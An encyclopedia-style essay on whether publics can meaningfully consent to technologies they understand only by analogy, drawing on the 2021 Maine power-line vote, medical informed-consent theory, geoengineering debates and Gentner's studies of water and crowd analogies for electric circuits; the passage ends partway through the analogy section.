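# Democratic consent to technologies the public can understand only by analogy

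## The problem, and three technologies few people understand

Democratic consent to technology, a subject in political philosophy and science policy, concerns how a public can permit, tolerate or refuse a technology it lives under, and what its permission is worth when most people don't understand how the technology works. Democratic governments claim to rule with the consent of the governed, and in other parts of life people expect consent to be informed. A patient who signs a form without understanding the planned surgery, for example, has not meaningfully agreed to it. By that standard, the public's consent to much modern technology seems weak. Few citizens could explain how a power grid stays in balance, why a nuclear arsenal should deter an attack, or what a laboratory has changed in a modified seed. Most rely on comparisons with familiar things, such as a blueprint or an extension cord,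 and on the word of people who know more. Systems run by AI may add another difficulty, because other AI systems might be the only ones able to explain them.

### A vote on a power line

On 2 November 2021, voters in the US state of Maine voted on whether to ban "high-impact electric transmission lines" in a region called the Upper Kennebec. The question, a single 54-word sentence, also covered whether to require the state legislature to approve all other such lines, retroactively to 2020, and whether to require a two-thirds vote for lines on public land, retroactively to 2014. Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 1, Electric Transmission Line Restrictions and Legislative Approval Initiative (2021)* gives the sentence a reading level of grade 25, using a formula that converts the length of words and sentences into years of schooling but doesn't measure how hard the ideas are.

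The ideas were hard too. A voter could look up "high-impact" in the Maine Secretary of State's *Maine Citizen's Guide to the Referendum Election* (2021), which printed the whole bill. A line longer than 50 miles counted as high-impact if it carried direct current or could operate at 345 kilovolts or more. The voltage rule exempted any "generator interconnection transmission facility" and any line that the state's utilities commission found was mainly for keeping the supply reliable.

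The question named no project, but the law behind it blocked the New England Clean Energy Connect, as Chief Justice Stanfill (2022) later wrote for Maine's highest court in *NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks and Lands*. The 145-mile line would bring hydroelectric power from Québec through Maine to Massachusetts. The utilities commission had already approved it unanimously in May 2019, after many days of hearings and more than a thousand comments.

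The two campaigns raised $99.9 million between them. The line's developer and Hydro-Québec, which would supply the power, gave most of the money against the ban, while NextEra, an energy company with a gas-fired power plant in Maine, gave most of the money for it. Both sides gave voters something to picture. A state representative, Jennifer Poirier, said that Mainers were "not an extension cord for Massachusetts". The governor, Janet Mills, said the line would cut emissions by as much as taking 767,000 "gas guzzling cars" off the road. But a campaigner's comment in the official guide cited a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who ranked six of Hydro-Québec's reservoirs among the worst quarter of the world's hydroelectric plants for greenhouse gas emissions. The state printed a notice beneath such comments that it did not vouch for their truth, and ordinary voters had no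 way to settle the matter themselves.

Voters approved the ban by 243,943 votes to 168,143. By then the developer had spent almost $450 million. Stanfill and the other judges held that the ban could not apply retroactively if the developer had gained a right to finish the line by building substantially and in good faith. In April 2023 a jury unanimously found that it had. The line opened on 16 January 2026. In *Finally, New England's clean-energy transmission line is ready to go*, Shemkus explained it to readers as "something like an enormous extension cord", a comparison Poirier had used as an insult.

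The extension cord was an imperfect analogy, because it would not lead people to expect the supply to stop or reverse. Eight days after the line opened, severe cold led Québec to hold back power for its own customers (Peterson and Peterson, 2026, *New transmission line connecting Hydro-Quebec to ISO-NE begins commercial operations*, US Energy Information Administration). Flows on the new line stopped, and for more than a day New England as a whole sent Canada more electricity than it received.

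### Authorization, acceptance and legitimacy

The Maine case helps separate several things that people call "consent". Public authorization is a political community's decision, made through procedures it recognizes, to permit a technology and set its terms. Acceptance means that people tolerate or use a technology, whether or not anyone asked them.

Someone who voted for the ban in 2021 and switched on a lamp in Maine in February 2026 may well have used power from the line. Using the power shows acceptance but does not amount to permission, since the electorate rejected the line the one time it voted on it. The developer could answer that the commission had approved the line after public hearings, as state law required. But supporters of the ban had argued in the voter guide that "unelected bureaucrats" had silenced Mainers. They were disputing delegation, which means handing a decision to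 others who stay answerable to those who handed it over, and whether the commission was answerable enough. The dispute continued after the vote. In 2025 the legislature narrowly exempted lines that win a competitive state contract from the approval the voters had demanded. One legislator objected that this went against the will of the people, but the people had also elected the legislature.

Voters can also authorize a technology without understanding it. If about 38,000 of the yes voters had voted no, the line would have gone ahead with the electorate's direct approval, even though voters would have understood direct current no better than they did when they voted for the ban. Few people would say that the vote would then have been void, which is a puzzle for anyone who thinks consent has to be informed. Either the voters' ignorance did not matter, or elections give permission in a different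 way than a patient's signature does.

Legitimacy, in the normative sense, is the right to rule, which is different from being obeyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate when its people believe in it, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. In Weber's sense, a population that trusts its engineers has already made their rule legitimate, but in the normative sense the population may be mistaken and the engineers may have no right to be obeyed. Only the normative sense lets us ask whether a widely accepted technology should have had the public's permission.

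John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, argued that that right depended on consent. In his account, political authority starts with individuals, and a government holds it only if they have transferred it, expressly or tacitly. Locke applied this test to how a government continues to perform as well as to its founding, which matters for technologies that outlive the people who first agreed to them. The weak point is tacit consent. If using the roads or the electricity supply counts as agreeing to them, then consent means only acceptance, and it is hard to say what would count as refusing.

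The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an account of authority that does not start from consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an authority is normally justified if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by working things out alone. This fits expert rule fairly well, since most people are safer if grid operators decide how to run the grid, whatever their own views on the matter. But someone has to judge whether the operators do serve people better, and the public is badly placed to judge that on technical matters, so Raz's account does not remove the problem of public ignorance.

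### What laypeople cannot see

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a devastating reply. Van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* describes how governments conceal the weapons' costs, the risk of accidents and the plans for their use. In the United States, the president alone has the legal authority to launch nuclear weapons. Whether the threat works depends on how adversaries perceive it, so van Buuren calls the difficulty of deterring them "fundamentally unknowable".

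An electricity grid connects power stations to users through lines and control rooms, and its operators must constantly match supply to demand. Householders see only the socket and the bill. When oil overtook gas as a source of New England's electricity during the cold spell of January 2026, nobody could have noticed the change by looking at their lights.

Genetic modification alters an organism's DNA directly, for instance by adding a gene from another species. A shopper cannot see or taste the change, and could not repeat the tests meant to show whether the food is safe.

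Surveys suggest how far this ignorance goes, though some record how familiar people say they are with a subject and others test what they know. In February 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs polled 1,133 American adults. Only 30 percent called themselves at least somewhat familiar with US nuclear weapons policy, and 40 percent with the concept of deterrence. While 58 percent said they knew too little to judge whether the weapons did them personally more good or harm, 63 percent believed the weapons had been effective at preventing conflict with other countries, so at least a fifth must have held both views. An older web survey of 816 people, published by the research institute RTI, included a test of knowledge about electricity. Just 38 percent could name coal as the country's largest source of power at the time.

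The difference between feeling informed and being informed is large. For a study of genetically modified food, researchers asked more than 2,000 American and European adults how well they understood the subject and then tested them. The most extreme opponents rated their knowledge highest and scored lowest, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019). The published paper, *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, so the pattern doesn't apply to strong opinions on every subject. The finding is still a reason to be careful with the nuclear figures, which rest entirely on self-reports. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs gives the same warning.

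Voters have made laws about technologies they did not understand. In March 2004, voters in Mendocino County, California, banned growing genetically modified organisms, with 57 percent in favour, as *GMO-free America?* recounts. One surviving copy of the ordinance defines DNA as "a complex protein", which is wrong. Another correctly calls it "a complex nucleic acid", and both call DNA the organism's "blueprint". If people voted on the first wording, they approved a mistake that any geneticist could have corrected. But a voter could have good reasons for wanting the ban that do not depend on the chemistry, such as protecting organic farms.

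### Few humans, or none

Specialists are laypeople outside their own field. In the short essay *The Role of Experts and Science in Democracy* (2023), a writer with a doctorate in physics admits to having no idea which approaches to controlled nuclear fusion are the most promising. The writer also suggests that a sovereign people may be entitled to delegate specialized questions to experts it chooses. Such delegation is reasonable only if it is reasonable to believe experts one cannot check.

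Epistemic dependence means believing something on the word of others because one cannot check it oneself. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) explains how this can be rational. Suppose an expert has evidence that a certain reservoir gives off more greenhouse gas than a coal plant. Hardwig argued that a layperson without this evidence may rationally believe the claim if they have good reasons to think the expert has done the necessary research. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, cannot judge its quality and does not understand how the results support the conclusion. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture found out more, which Hardwig thought paradoxical.

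The layperson's reasons in this argument concern the expert's competence and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. One person may rely on a second who relies on a third, but a sound chain "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence".

For the physical workings of the three technologies, the chains end with people who understand them. Nuclear physicists understand how a warhead explodes, grid engineers understand why a line trips, and geneticists understand what an inserted gene does. Even though the public doesn't understand these things, somebody can explain them, and a rival specialist can catch a bad explanation.

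An AI-run system is a service or piece of infrastructure in which AI, rather than a human operator, makes the routine decisions. When power flows between Québec and New England stopped in January 2026, two government analysts could tell the public why within a week. If an AI-run system had been scheduling the power, the reason might have been just as simple, or it might have lain in a pattern across thousands of quantities that only another AI could trace and explain. In that case, an engineer could pass on the explanation but would be in the same position as a layperson. No human would have the evidence for it, or perhaps the ability to get that evidence, and there would be no human expert to vouch for it.

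It is debatable whether this problem is new or a larger version of an old one, and Hardwig offers some support for the second view. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the work involved two and a half million photographs, to isolate and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. Hardwig suggested that perhaps only the community knew the result, and no individual did. If a society can accept that, it is already normal that "no single human understands." Still, someone understood each piece of the physics, and a doubter could in principle have asked each of those people in turn, whereas an AI-run system may have pieces that nobody understands.

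Deterrence also blurs the contrast, because physicists can explain the bomb but no expert can show that the threat of using it will keep working. Understanding how a device works has never guaranteed understanding its effects on the world, and publics have lived under nuclear arsenals anyway.

It is also unclear whether the "someone" at the end of the chain has to be human. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees with Hardwig that people depend on experts but rejects the idea that this leaves them without evidence. If a reliable source's word is evidence, then an AI's long record of correct explanations might be evidence too, and the public's position would be less strange than it looks. But that record would be hard to establish. Hardwig observed that bias or bad faith matters less among fellow experts, because they can detect it by testing one another's arguments.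 If no human can test an AI's explanation, other AI systems would have to, and the public would need a reason to trust those too.

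## Informed consent, and whether a whole public can give it

Medicine has the most developed rules about consent, so people who want a standard for public consent often borrow from it. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, after being told the relevant facts and understanding them. Before an operation, for example, the surgeon must disclose the risks and alternatives, and the patient usually gives permission with a signature.

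Informed consent became the dominant doctrine in medicine only during the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes ancient Greek advice to doctors, in the Hippocratic tradition, to conceal most things from the patient. In one of the oldest comparisons between patients and citizens, Plato argued against democracy by saying that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as the sick should go to a physician.

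### What the conditions protect

Disclosure protects patients from deceit and makes it easier to hold a doctor to account later. Understanding lets patients apply their own values, about which doctors have no special knowledge. Requiring consent to be voluntary stops others from obtaining it by threats. Requiring competence protects people who cannot weigh a decision, for whom doctors rely on an advance directive or a proxy. Requiring permission gives patients the final say over what happens to their bodies.

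That final say is stronger for a refusal than for an agreement. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him. Doctors still may not operate, even though the same misunderstanding would have undermined his consent. If this rule held for publics, the Maine voters' ignorance would have invalidated a vote for the power line but not their ban on it. But the rule makes most sense for intrusions into someone's body. A power line through a forest does not intrude on anyone's body, and refusing it burdens other people, so the rule would need a separate defence in politics.

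Philosophers disagree about what justifies requiring informed consent, and some of their justifications apply to a public more easily than others. The special relation people have to their own bodies gives little reason to seek a public's consent to a reactor or a seed. The idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control applies more easily to a public. It explains why research participants may leave a trial at any point, and political philosophers already use it to judge governments.

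### How much a patient has to understand

No patient is fully informed. People who join a medical trial need to know its main risks but not the history of the disease. The law has used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors usually mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would find relevant given her values. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have moved away from the first standard, partly because they think patients should decide which information matters.

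People often do not understand what is disclosed to them. Many participants in clinical trials do not realize that they might receive a placebo, or that the trial's purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to treat them. Some philosophers think this makes their consent invalid. Others think consent is valid if the researchers gave participants a fair opportunity to understand, or if participants know how poor their understanding is and choose to go ahead anyway.

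*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* proposes a still lower standard, under which people need to understand only that they are consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what they are consenting to. Most adults could meet this standard for a power line without knowing any physics. It is less clear whether Maine's voters met it, because the ballot question did not name the project that the ban would block, and a voter who had missed the campaign could have read the question without learning what was at stake.

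Patients can also waive some of their rights. A patient who would rather not hear about frightening risks may ask the doctor to decide, which is easiest to defend if she can later take the decision back. Bioethicists are warier of blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best. Some rights, perhaps including the right to leave a clinical trial, may be impossible to waive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a parallel in democratic politics, where citizens delegate many decisions to representatives but cannot waive their right to vote.

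Informed consent requires very little for minor procedures. A busy nurse does not owe an ignorant patient a long explanation of the remote risks of a sterile needle. It requires more when an intervention is risky, controversial or heavily dependent on values. By those criteria, a nuclear arsenal should need stronger consent than almost any surgery. Yet governments usually ask individuals for almost nothing when a policy covers everyone. They change traffic rules, which can affect accident rates on a large scale, without getting each driver's consent.

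### Why voters are not patients

In *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011), Zwolinski asked what could justify requiring patients, but not voters, to be informed. Voters need not know who the other candidate is, let alone the evidence about any policy. Yet their decisions authorize force, sometimes deadly, and affect other people as well as themselves. Zwolinski suggested that this should, if anything, raise the standard for voters.

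*Democracy as Uninformed Non‐Consent* (2019) argues that democracies cannot serve as vehicles of consent, whether informed or not. This view has some merit, because a patient gives up a protection that belongs only to her, while a voter helps make a rule that also binds the people who voted against it. The Mainers who opposed the ban did not consent to it in the way a patient consents to surgery.

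The vote may still have given some kind of permission, because public authorization can bind dissenters even though they did not agree. Zwolinski's worry remains, since people have more reason to be careful when they decide for others. Part of the reply is that other institutions limit the harm that ignorant voters can do. In Maine, for example, the courts protected a developer that had already built in good faith, but such protections do not make voters better informed.

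### When a decision affects a whole group

Planners, engineers and business ethicists have tried to apply informed consent to everyone whom a project affects. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that these attempts fail, for three reasons. Nobody can identify the affected group precisely enough. Consent gives each individual a veto, which is unrealistic for a large project. Most importantly for Hansson, asking for consent focuses on whether people will accept a finished proposal, when they should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

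How hard it is to identify everyone affected depends on the technology. The builder of a dam can list the households whose land the reservoir will cover, but will have more trouble listing everyone who fishes downstream or might one day buy the power. Manufacturers have used nanomaterials, which are substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, in products from sports equipment to shoe polish. A manufacturer can name the workers who handle these materials, but not everyone who might come into contact with particles that escape. A climate intervention such as spraying sulphate particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight affects everybody, so the group is easy to describe, but it includes people who are not yet born and cannot be asked.

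Hansson's point about the veto is harder to answer. A patient who refuses surgery stops only her own surgery, but one household that refuses a dam could deprive a whole region of the dam's electricity. With a climate intervention, a single person could overrule billions, while someone who wanted the intervention would have no matching right to make it happen. Refusing would also leave everyone with a warming climate, which many of them never agreed to either.

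Some defenders of collective consent would drop the veto and give each person a say in proportion to how much they have at stake. A family about to lose its home would count for more than one about to lose the view from its windows. This seems fairer than counting them equally, but someone has to measure the stakes, and the family losing its home could still be outvoted, which makes the procedure look more like a weighted vote than like consent.

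Hansson's third reason applies to all the cases. By the time a villager receives a consent form, someone else has chosen hydropower, the river and the height of the dam. A shopper can refuse a shoe polish but cannot redirect the research that produced it. Someone asked about sulphate particles may think the money should have gone into cutting emissions. The same complaint applies to medicine, where patients often face one proposed treatment that they can only accept or refuse. Doctors are supposed to mention the alternatives, but that gives patients no part in developing them.

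The argument allows for individual consent where a company deals with its own customers and employees. Personal data may be another suitable case, because an official can usually leave one person's record out of a database and keep the rest, so one refusal does not decide the matter for everyone. An article on openDemocracy applies the Nuremberg Code's conditions for medical research to government and concludes that nobody should store or share people's data without their active consent.

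### Medicine and technology compared

Hansson's objections mostly concern scale. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, set scale aside and still found important differences between the two fields.

One difference is that patients rarely need to debate the purpose of medicine before agreeing to a treatment, because most people agree that restoring health is worthwhile. Technologies serve many purposes, which people dispute. Opponents of 3G mobile phone antennas, for instance, dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". A consent procedure that described the radiation risk but did not let people question the need for the antennas would have missed part of their objection.

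Medicine also differs from technology in that experts estimate the risk of an operation and the patient decides whether it is worth taking. With technology, these two tasks tend to mix. Asveld argued that estimates of technological risk depend more than medical ones on assumptions about how people will use a product, what might make it fail and how it will affect its surroundings. Finally, a patient who sees a doctor has already accepted the basic premises of medicine, while people who live near a new antenna have not accepted anything comparable.

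Asveld concluded that technology needs wider debate than medicine but that each individual's judgement should be less binding. The case for wider debate is convincing, but the claim about individual judgement is weaker as a defence of leaving the decision to experts. If estimating a risk involves value judgements, experts have less claim to settle it alone, even if no single layperson should settle it either. Asveld also observed that loyalty among doctors makes public controversy less likely, so doctors may seem to agree about medical risks partly because patients never hear about their disputes.

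### Consent to uncertain risks

Another objection is that nobody can give informed consent to a risk that science does not yet understand. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) considered this objection for nanomaterials, whose hazards toxicologists had not agreed on. They replied that medicine faces the same problem. Drugs turn out to have unexpected side effects after they reach the market, and people who join trials of experimental drugs accept even more uncertainty. Participants need an honest account of what researchers do not know. A statement such as "nobody has tested this for long-term effects" is also information, if it is true and the person understands it.

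Spruit and colleagues accepted that much exposure to nanomaterials is collective and therefore unsuitable for informed consent. They confined their proposal to workers and consumers, the two groups for which Hansson had left the possibility open. Even there, the relationship between whoever imposes a risk and whoever bears it can undermine consent. They looked at how much one depends on the other, how close the two are personally, and whether they share interests. A worker may understand the hazard but agree because she cannot afford to lose the job. A consumer is freer to refuse but may never hear from the distant company that made the product.

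This reply addresses uncertainty well but consent only in part. It shows how an employer might properly ask a worker to handle a new powder, but not how to seek consent from someone who lives downstream from the factory and has no contract with anyone.

### Three kinds of consent to changing the climate

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considered geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate system to counter climate change, as the case that calls for the most collective consent. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for governing geoengineering, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. Wong distinguished this explicit consent from two other kinds.

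Implied consent is permission inferred from what people have accepted elsewhere. The argument is that people who already live with a technology of similar risk have in effect accepted this one. This argument requires a common measure of risk, which is hard to find when nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that people bring the same values to every decision, and it gives power to whoever claims to know the measure. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being rational and well informed.

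Critics have called sulphate spraying undemocratic because nobody could opt out of it or directly control its course. Wong replied that this criticism assumes a participatory ideal of democracy, in which people must take part in decisions themselves. Someone who prefers representative democracy might think it enough that people would consent to the institutions that decide. Wong argued that anyone who demands a particular kind of consent should defend the political ideal behind it, but did not choose between the two ideals.

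The point is fair, so being unable to ask everyone does not settle whether a climate intervention could be legitimate. But explicit consent is stronger than the other two kinds because somebody has actually said yes. The other two rely on an inference, and need a further reason why it should count as permission.

### What an informed public would have decided

Hypothetical consent looks attractive when real voters know little. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, has proposed that the scientific research agenda should match what citizens would choose in ideal, informed deliberation. James Fishkin, a political theorist, developed deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people learn about an issue, discuss it and vote. The results are meant to estimate what the whole public would think if it did the same. Keren scrutinizes both ideas in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic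 Consent*.

The model is again medical. When a patient is unconscious, a surrogate should normally choose what the patient would have chosen. If doctors are certain that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should withhold it, even if it would serve his medical interests best. Keren set out the conditions under which this reasoning applies, and a version for the public needs all of them:

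1. An informed decision by the public would have authority, but the public has not made one.
2. The public is incapable of making an informed decision.
3. Someone else can find out what it would decide.

The claim about authority is plausible for many questions of technology policy, at least within one country. The claim about incapacity is much weaker, because a public, unlike an unconscious patient, can answer, and being uninformed does not make it incompetent. When a competent patient is uninformed, the doctor has a duty to explain, and a surrogate who stepped in would be taking over a decision that still belonged to the patient. A public would count as incapable only if serious attempts to inform it had failed or there was no time to make them.

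As for finding out what the public would decide, Keren saw no reason in principle why researchers could not do it, and deliberative polls have already guided energy policy in Texas and spending on infrastructure in the Chinese city of Wenling. But the results depend on how somebody adds up people's views. Suppose three well-informed citizens are considering a dam:

| | Will the dam cut emissions? | If it will, should the state build it? | Should the state build it? |
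|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for building the dam and rejects the dam. Keren used a case with this structure, known as the discursive dilemma, to argue that following a majority's hypothetical decision may not mean following the majority's principles. The case also supports a more practical objection, that whoever models the informed public makes the decision. A modeller who counts views about the reasons will report that the public wants the dam, while one who counts views about the conclusion will report the opposite. Before either count, someone has chosen which facts the imaginary public knows and which experts it hears.

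The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that algorithms or large language models could reliably predict which treatments patients would later be glad to have had. A government could try to make similar predictions about its citizens, who would need some way to contest the predictions.

Real votes also depend on rules for counting and on who controls the information. Keren answered that a real decision commits a community in a way that a hypothetical one does not. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had made the same point about contracts, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Because a community is made up of many people, following a hypothetical majority's values may also sacrifice the interests of people outside that majority, whereas following an unconscious patient's values may sacrifice the patient's own.

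Keren still thought deliberative polls could be informative, because their members have interests like the public's and knowledge closer to the experts'. If the members come to agree with the experts, other citizens have reason to suspect that their own disagreement comes from ignorance. If they keep the public's original view, the experts should consider whether different interests or a lack of trust explain the dispute. Hypothetical consent is therefore useful as evidence before a decision, though it cannot replace the decision.

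### Does legitimacy require participation?

Hansson wanted the public to take part in decisions instead of consenting to them. Some philosophers doubt that even participation is necessary. *Public Participation, Legitimate Political Decisions, and Controversial Technologies* (Landes, Andersen and Kappel 2017) introduced a collection of articles on the question. In one of them, Andreas Christiansen, Karin Joench-Clausen and Klemens Kappel criticized what they called the Public Participation Paradigm. According to this paradigm, ordinary democratic procedures are not enough for controversial science. Laypeople and scientists must also deliberate as equals, and policymakers must give weight to their recommendations.

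Christiansen and colleagues tested this claim against leading theories of legitimacy, using genetically modified crops as the example. On one theory, a policy is legitimate if everyone affected would accept it when fully rational and informed, so objections that rest on factual mistakes don't count against it. John Rawls held that citizens should justify coercive laws by reasons that all reasonable people can share. The belief that modified crops are wrong because they are unnatural is not such a reason, so on his view it cannot justify a ban.

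Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier give more weight to personal and religious convictions, which on their theory can defeat a coercive law. But a law probably does not coerce people merely by letting others grow a crop they dislike. Ordinary elections and legislation, which most people think sufficient for taxes and schools, seem to satisfy theories that base legitimacy on fair procedures. The three philosophers accepted that special forums might repair a debate that had shut people out, but they did not think the European debate about modified crops had done so.

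A defender of participation can first question the critics' choice of theories. John Dryzek, whom Wong quotes, holds that decisions are legitimate to the extent that they receive reflective assent through deliberation by everyone subject to them. On that account, participation is part of what makes a decision legitimate, and the critics concede that a theory of this kind would support participation. They have shown only that several influential theories of legitimacy don't require special forums, so legitimacy itself may still require them.

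Their argument also relies on knowing which objections an informed person would drop. If Asveld is right that estimates of technological risk contain value judgements, scientists cannot always tell mistakes from disagreements about values by themselves. Modified crops are also a favourable example for the critics, because opponents had years to make their case in public. A debate about nuclear weapons, held under official secrecy, might well need repair.

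However, if legitimacy depends on deliberation by everyone subject to a decision, a participatory forum of a few dozen people falls as far short as a parliament does, and voters can at least remove a parliament. Defenders of such forums have to explain why people who did not take part should accept the result. Landes and colleagues listed related questions that remain open, including who counts as affected and how well informed participants must be.

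### The conditions for a public

Each condition for a patient's informed consent has a collective counterpart. Together, these counterparts set a standard for public authorization, though they do not let a public consent exactly as a patient does.

Disclosure would mean publishing the main risks, the uncertainties, the alternatives and who stands to gain, in enough detail for opponents to check the claims. The best standard is to include what a reasonable citizen would want to know, since a professional standard would let experts decide what to leave out. Maine's official guide met part of this standard by printing the whole bill. It did less well on the two campaigns' claims, which the state published without vouching for them.

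To give informed consent, citizens should know that a decision is under way, how they can support or oppose it, what it would permit and how it might seriously harm them. Every voter would not need to know how a transmission line works, since patients can consent to treatment without comparable technical knowledge. Some people need to understand more, and the rest of the public needs a way to question them.

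Competence would belong to institutions more than to individuals. A legislature, commission or electorate would be competent if it could gather evidence, hear the people affected and correct its mistakes. A public might be disqualified if it had no way to get reliable information, but not because its members scored poorly on a science quiz.

Voluntariness is the most difficult condition to apply to a whole public, because a country that depends on a technology may have no tolerable alternative. Even in medicine, philosophers disagree about whether lacking a tolerable alternative makes consent involuntary. A patient can validly agree to an unpleasant drug when the only other option is death. One proposal is that consent fails when the person making the offer has unfairly removed the other options. By that test, a government would invalidate the public's consent if it let every alternative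 disappear before consulting them, but not if it faced a real shortage of options.

The public would give permission through a recognized procedure, specify what it was allowing and on what terms, and keep some way to withdraw it. A majority could give permission, because most projects would be impossible if everyone had a veto. But the people who stood to lose most would need protection that a majority could not easily remove. Individual consent would still apply wherever one person could refuse without deciding for everyone else. For example, if a legislature permitted factories to use a new nanomaterial, each worker would still be entitled to refuse to handle it.

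## What an analogy lets people understand

Citizens can do without the physics of a power line if they know what a decision would permit and how it could seriously harm them. Most will learn even this from an analogy, which people use to draw conclusions about something unfamiliar (the target) from something familiar (the base). When a Maine legislator said that Mainers were "not an extension cord", the cord was the base and the power line was the target. What a public can decide from an analogy depends on which conclusions people draw and how many of them are true.

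### Relations, and how they hang together

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes what people take from an analogy. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) explains it with the old comparison between a hydrogen atom and the solar system. Someone who hears the comparison first matches the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron. They then suppose that the relations between objects in the solar system (the base) also hold between their partners in the atom (the target). Since the sun attracts the planet and the planet goes around the sun, they infer that the nucleus attracts the electron and the electron goes around the nucleus.

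An analogy leaves out features that belong to one object alone. The sun is yellow and hot, but objecting that a nucleus isn't yellow would miss the point of comparing an atom to the solar system. A similar objection would be fair against a literal comparison, such as the claim that a system in Andromeda is like our solar system.

People don't carry over every relation either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, yet only the first relation seems to help us understand atoms. Gentner's explanation is that people favour relations that belong to a connected system. The gravitational attraction between two bodies with masses m and m′ at a distance r is Gmm′/r², where G is a constant. If the attraction weakens while the masses stay the same, the distance must have grown. The electrical attraction between a nucleus and an electron has the same form, with charges in place of masses,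 so the same reasoning works there. Temperature isn't part of that system, so people don't carry over "hotter than".

This has two consequences for anyone who relies on analogies to make a decision. The first is that amounts don't carry over. Nobody concludes from the comparison that a nucleus has the mass of the sun. An analogy can convey that one thing depends on another, but not how strongly, or how likely an accident is. With her 767,000 cars, Governor Mills was converting a quantity into a familiar unit, not drawing an analogy in this sense, and the comparison was as good as the emissions estimate behind it.

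Second, each inference drawn from an analogy is only a guess. Physicists worked out in the 1920s that electrons do not circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Gentner and Gentner expected people to check such guesses against what they already know about the target. But laypeople need the analogy because they know very little about the target, so they have little to check the guesses against.

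### A pipe and a crowd

Simple electric circuits are a good test of what an analogy lets people understand, because their workings are invisible and the right answers are certain. A battery's voltage pushes current through a resistor, which restricts it. By Ohm's law, the current equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so a 9-volt battery drives 3 amperes through a 3-ohm resistor.

Suppose somebody adds a second 3-ohm resistor. If it comes after the first on the same wire (in series), the current passes through both, so the total resistance is 6 ohms and the current falls to 1.5 amperes. If the second resistor sits on its own branch beside the first (in parallel), each branch still gets the full 9 volts and carries 3 amperes, so the battery supplies 6 amperes in total.

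According to *Electric fluid to electric current* (2019), teachers' most common analogy for a circuit is flowing water. A pump or a raised tank stands for the battery, a pipe for the wire and a narrow stretch of pipe for the resistor. Water pressure corresponds to voltage and the rate of flow to current. The analogy helps beginners distinguish voltage from current, which they often blend into one vague idea of strength.

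But people tend to think of the narrow stretch as an obstacle, and to reason that two obstacles must hold back more water than one. That is true of resistors in series but not in parallel. People who imagine a crowd passing through gates do better. Two gates in a row slow the crowd down, while two side by side let twice as many people through.

Gentner and Gentner interviewed someone who tried two analogies for an electric circuit. Thinking of pipes, this person decided that the circuit's two branches worked as "one big pipe of some obscure description" and predicted less current. When the interviewer suggested a crowd, the same person soon saw that "twice as many people can get through".

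The crowd analogy has a weakness too, because nothing in a crowd behaves much like a battery. Water tanks combine in the same way batteries do. The pressure at the outlet depends on the height of the water, so stacking one tank on top of another doubles the pressure, while two tanks side by side give the same pressure as one but last longer.

| Change to the circuit | Current | With obstacles in a pipe in mind | With gates for a crowd in mind |
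|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 amperes | | |
| Second resistor in series | 1.5 amperes | Less (right) | Less (right) |
| Second resistor in parallel | 6 amperes | Less (wrong) | More (right) |
| Second battery in series | 6 amperes | More (right) | More (right) |
| Second battery in parallel | 3 amperes | The same (right, for those who understand tanks) | No clear answer |

Water behaves like current in parallel resistors, since adding a second narrow pipe beside the first lets more water through. People go wrong because they carry over the rule that obstacles reduce the flow and overlook where the obstacles are. The mistake can matter at home, where appliances run in parallel. Each heater plugged into an extension cord adds to the current in the cord, and enough of them will overheat it, but a person who thinks of heaters as obstacles would expect the current to fall.

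### Two small experiments

Gentner and Gentner tested whether people reason with analogies to water and crowds or only borrow words from them and think in some other way. If analogies shape people's reasoning, people who use different analogies should get different problems right.

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics compared the current in each of the four altered circuits with the current in the simple one. They then reported whether they had thought of a flowing fluid, moving objects or something else. Those who had thought of a fluid did better on batteries than on resistors, and those who had thought of moving objects did better on resistors. Borrowed vocabulary would not explain this difference, since calling current a "flow" does not help anyone with batteries.

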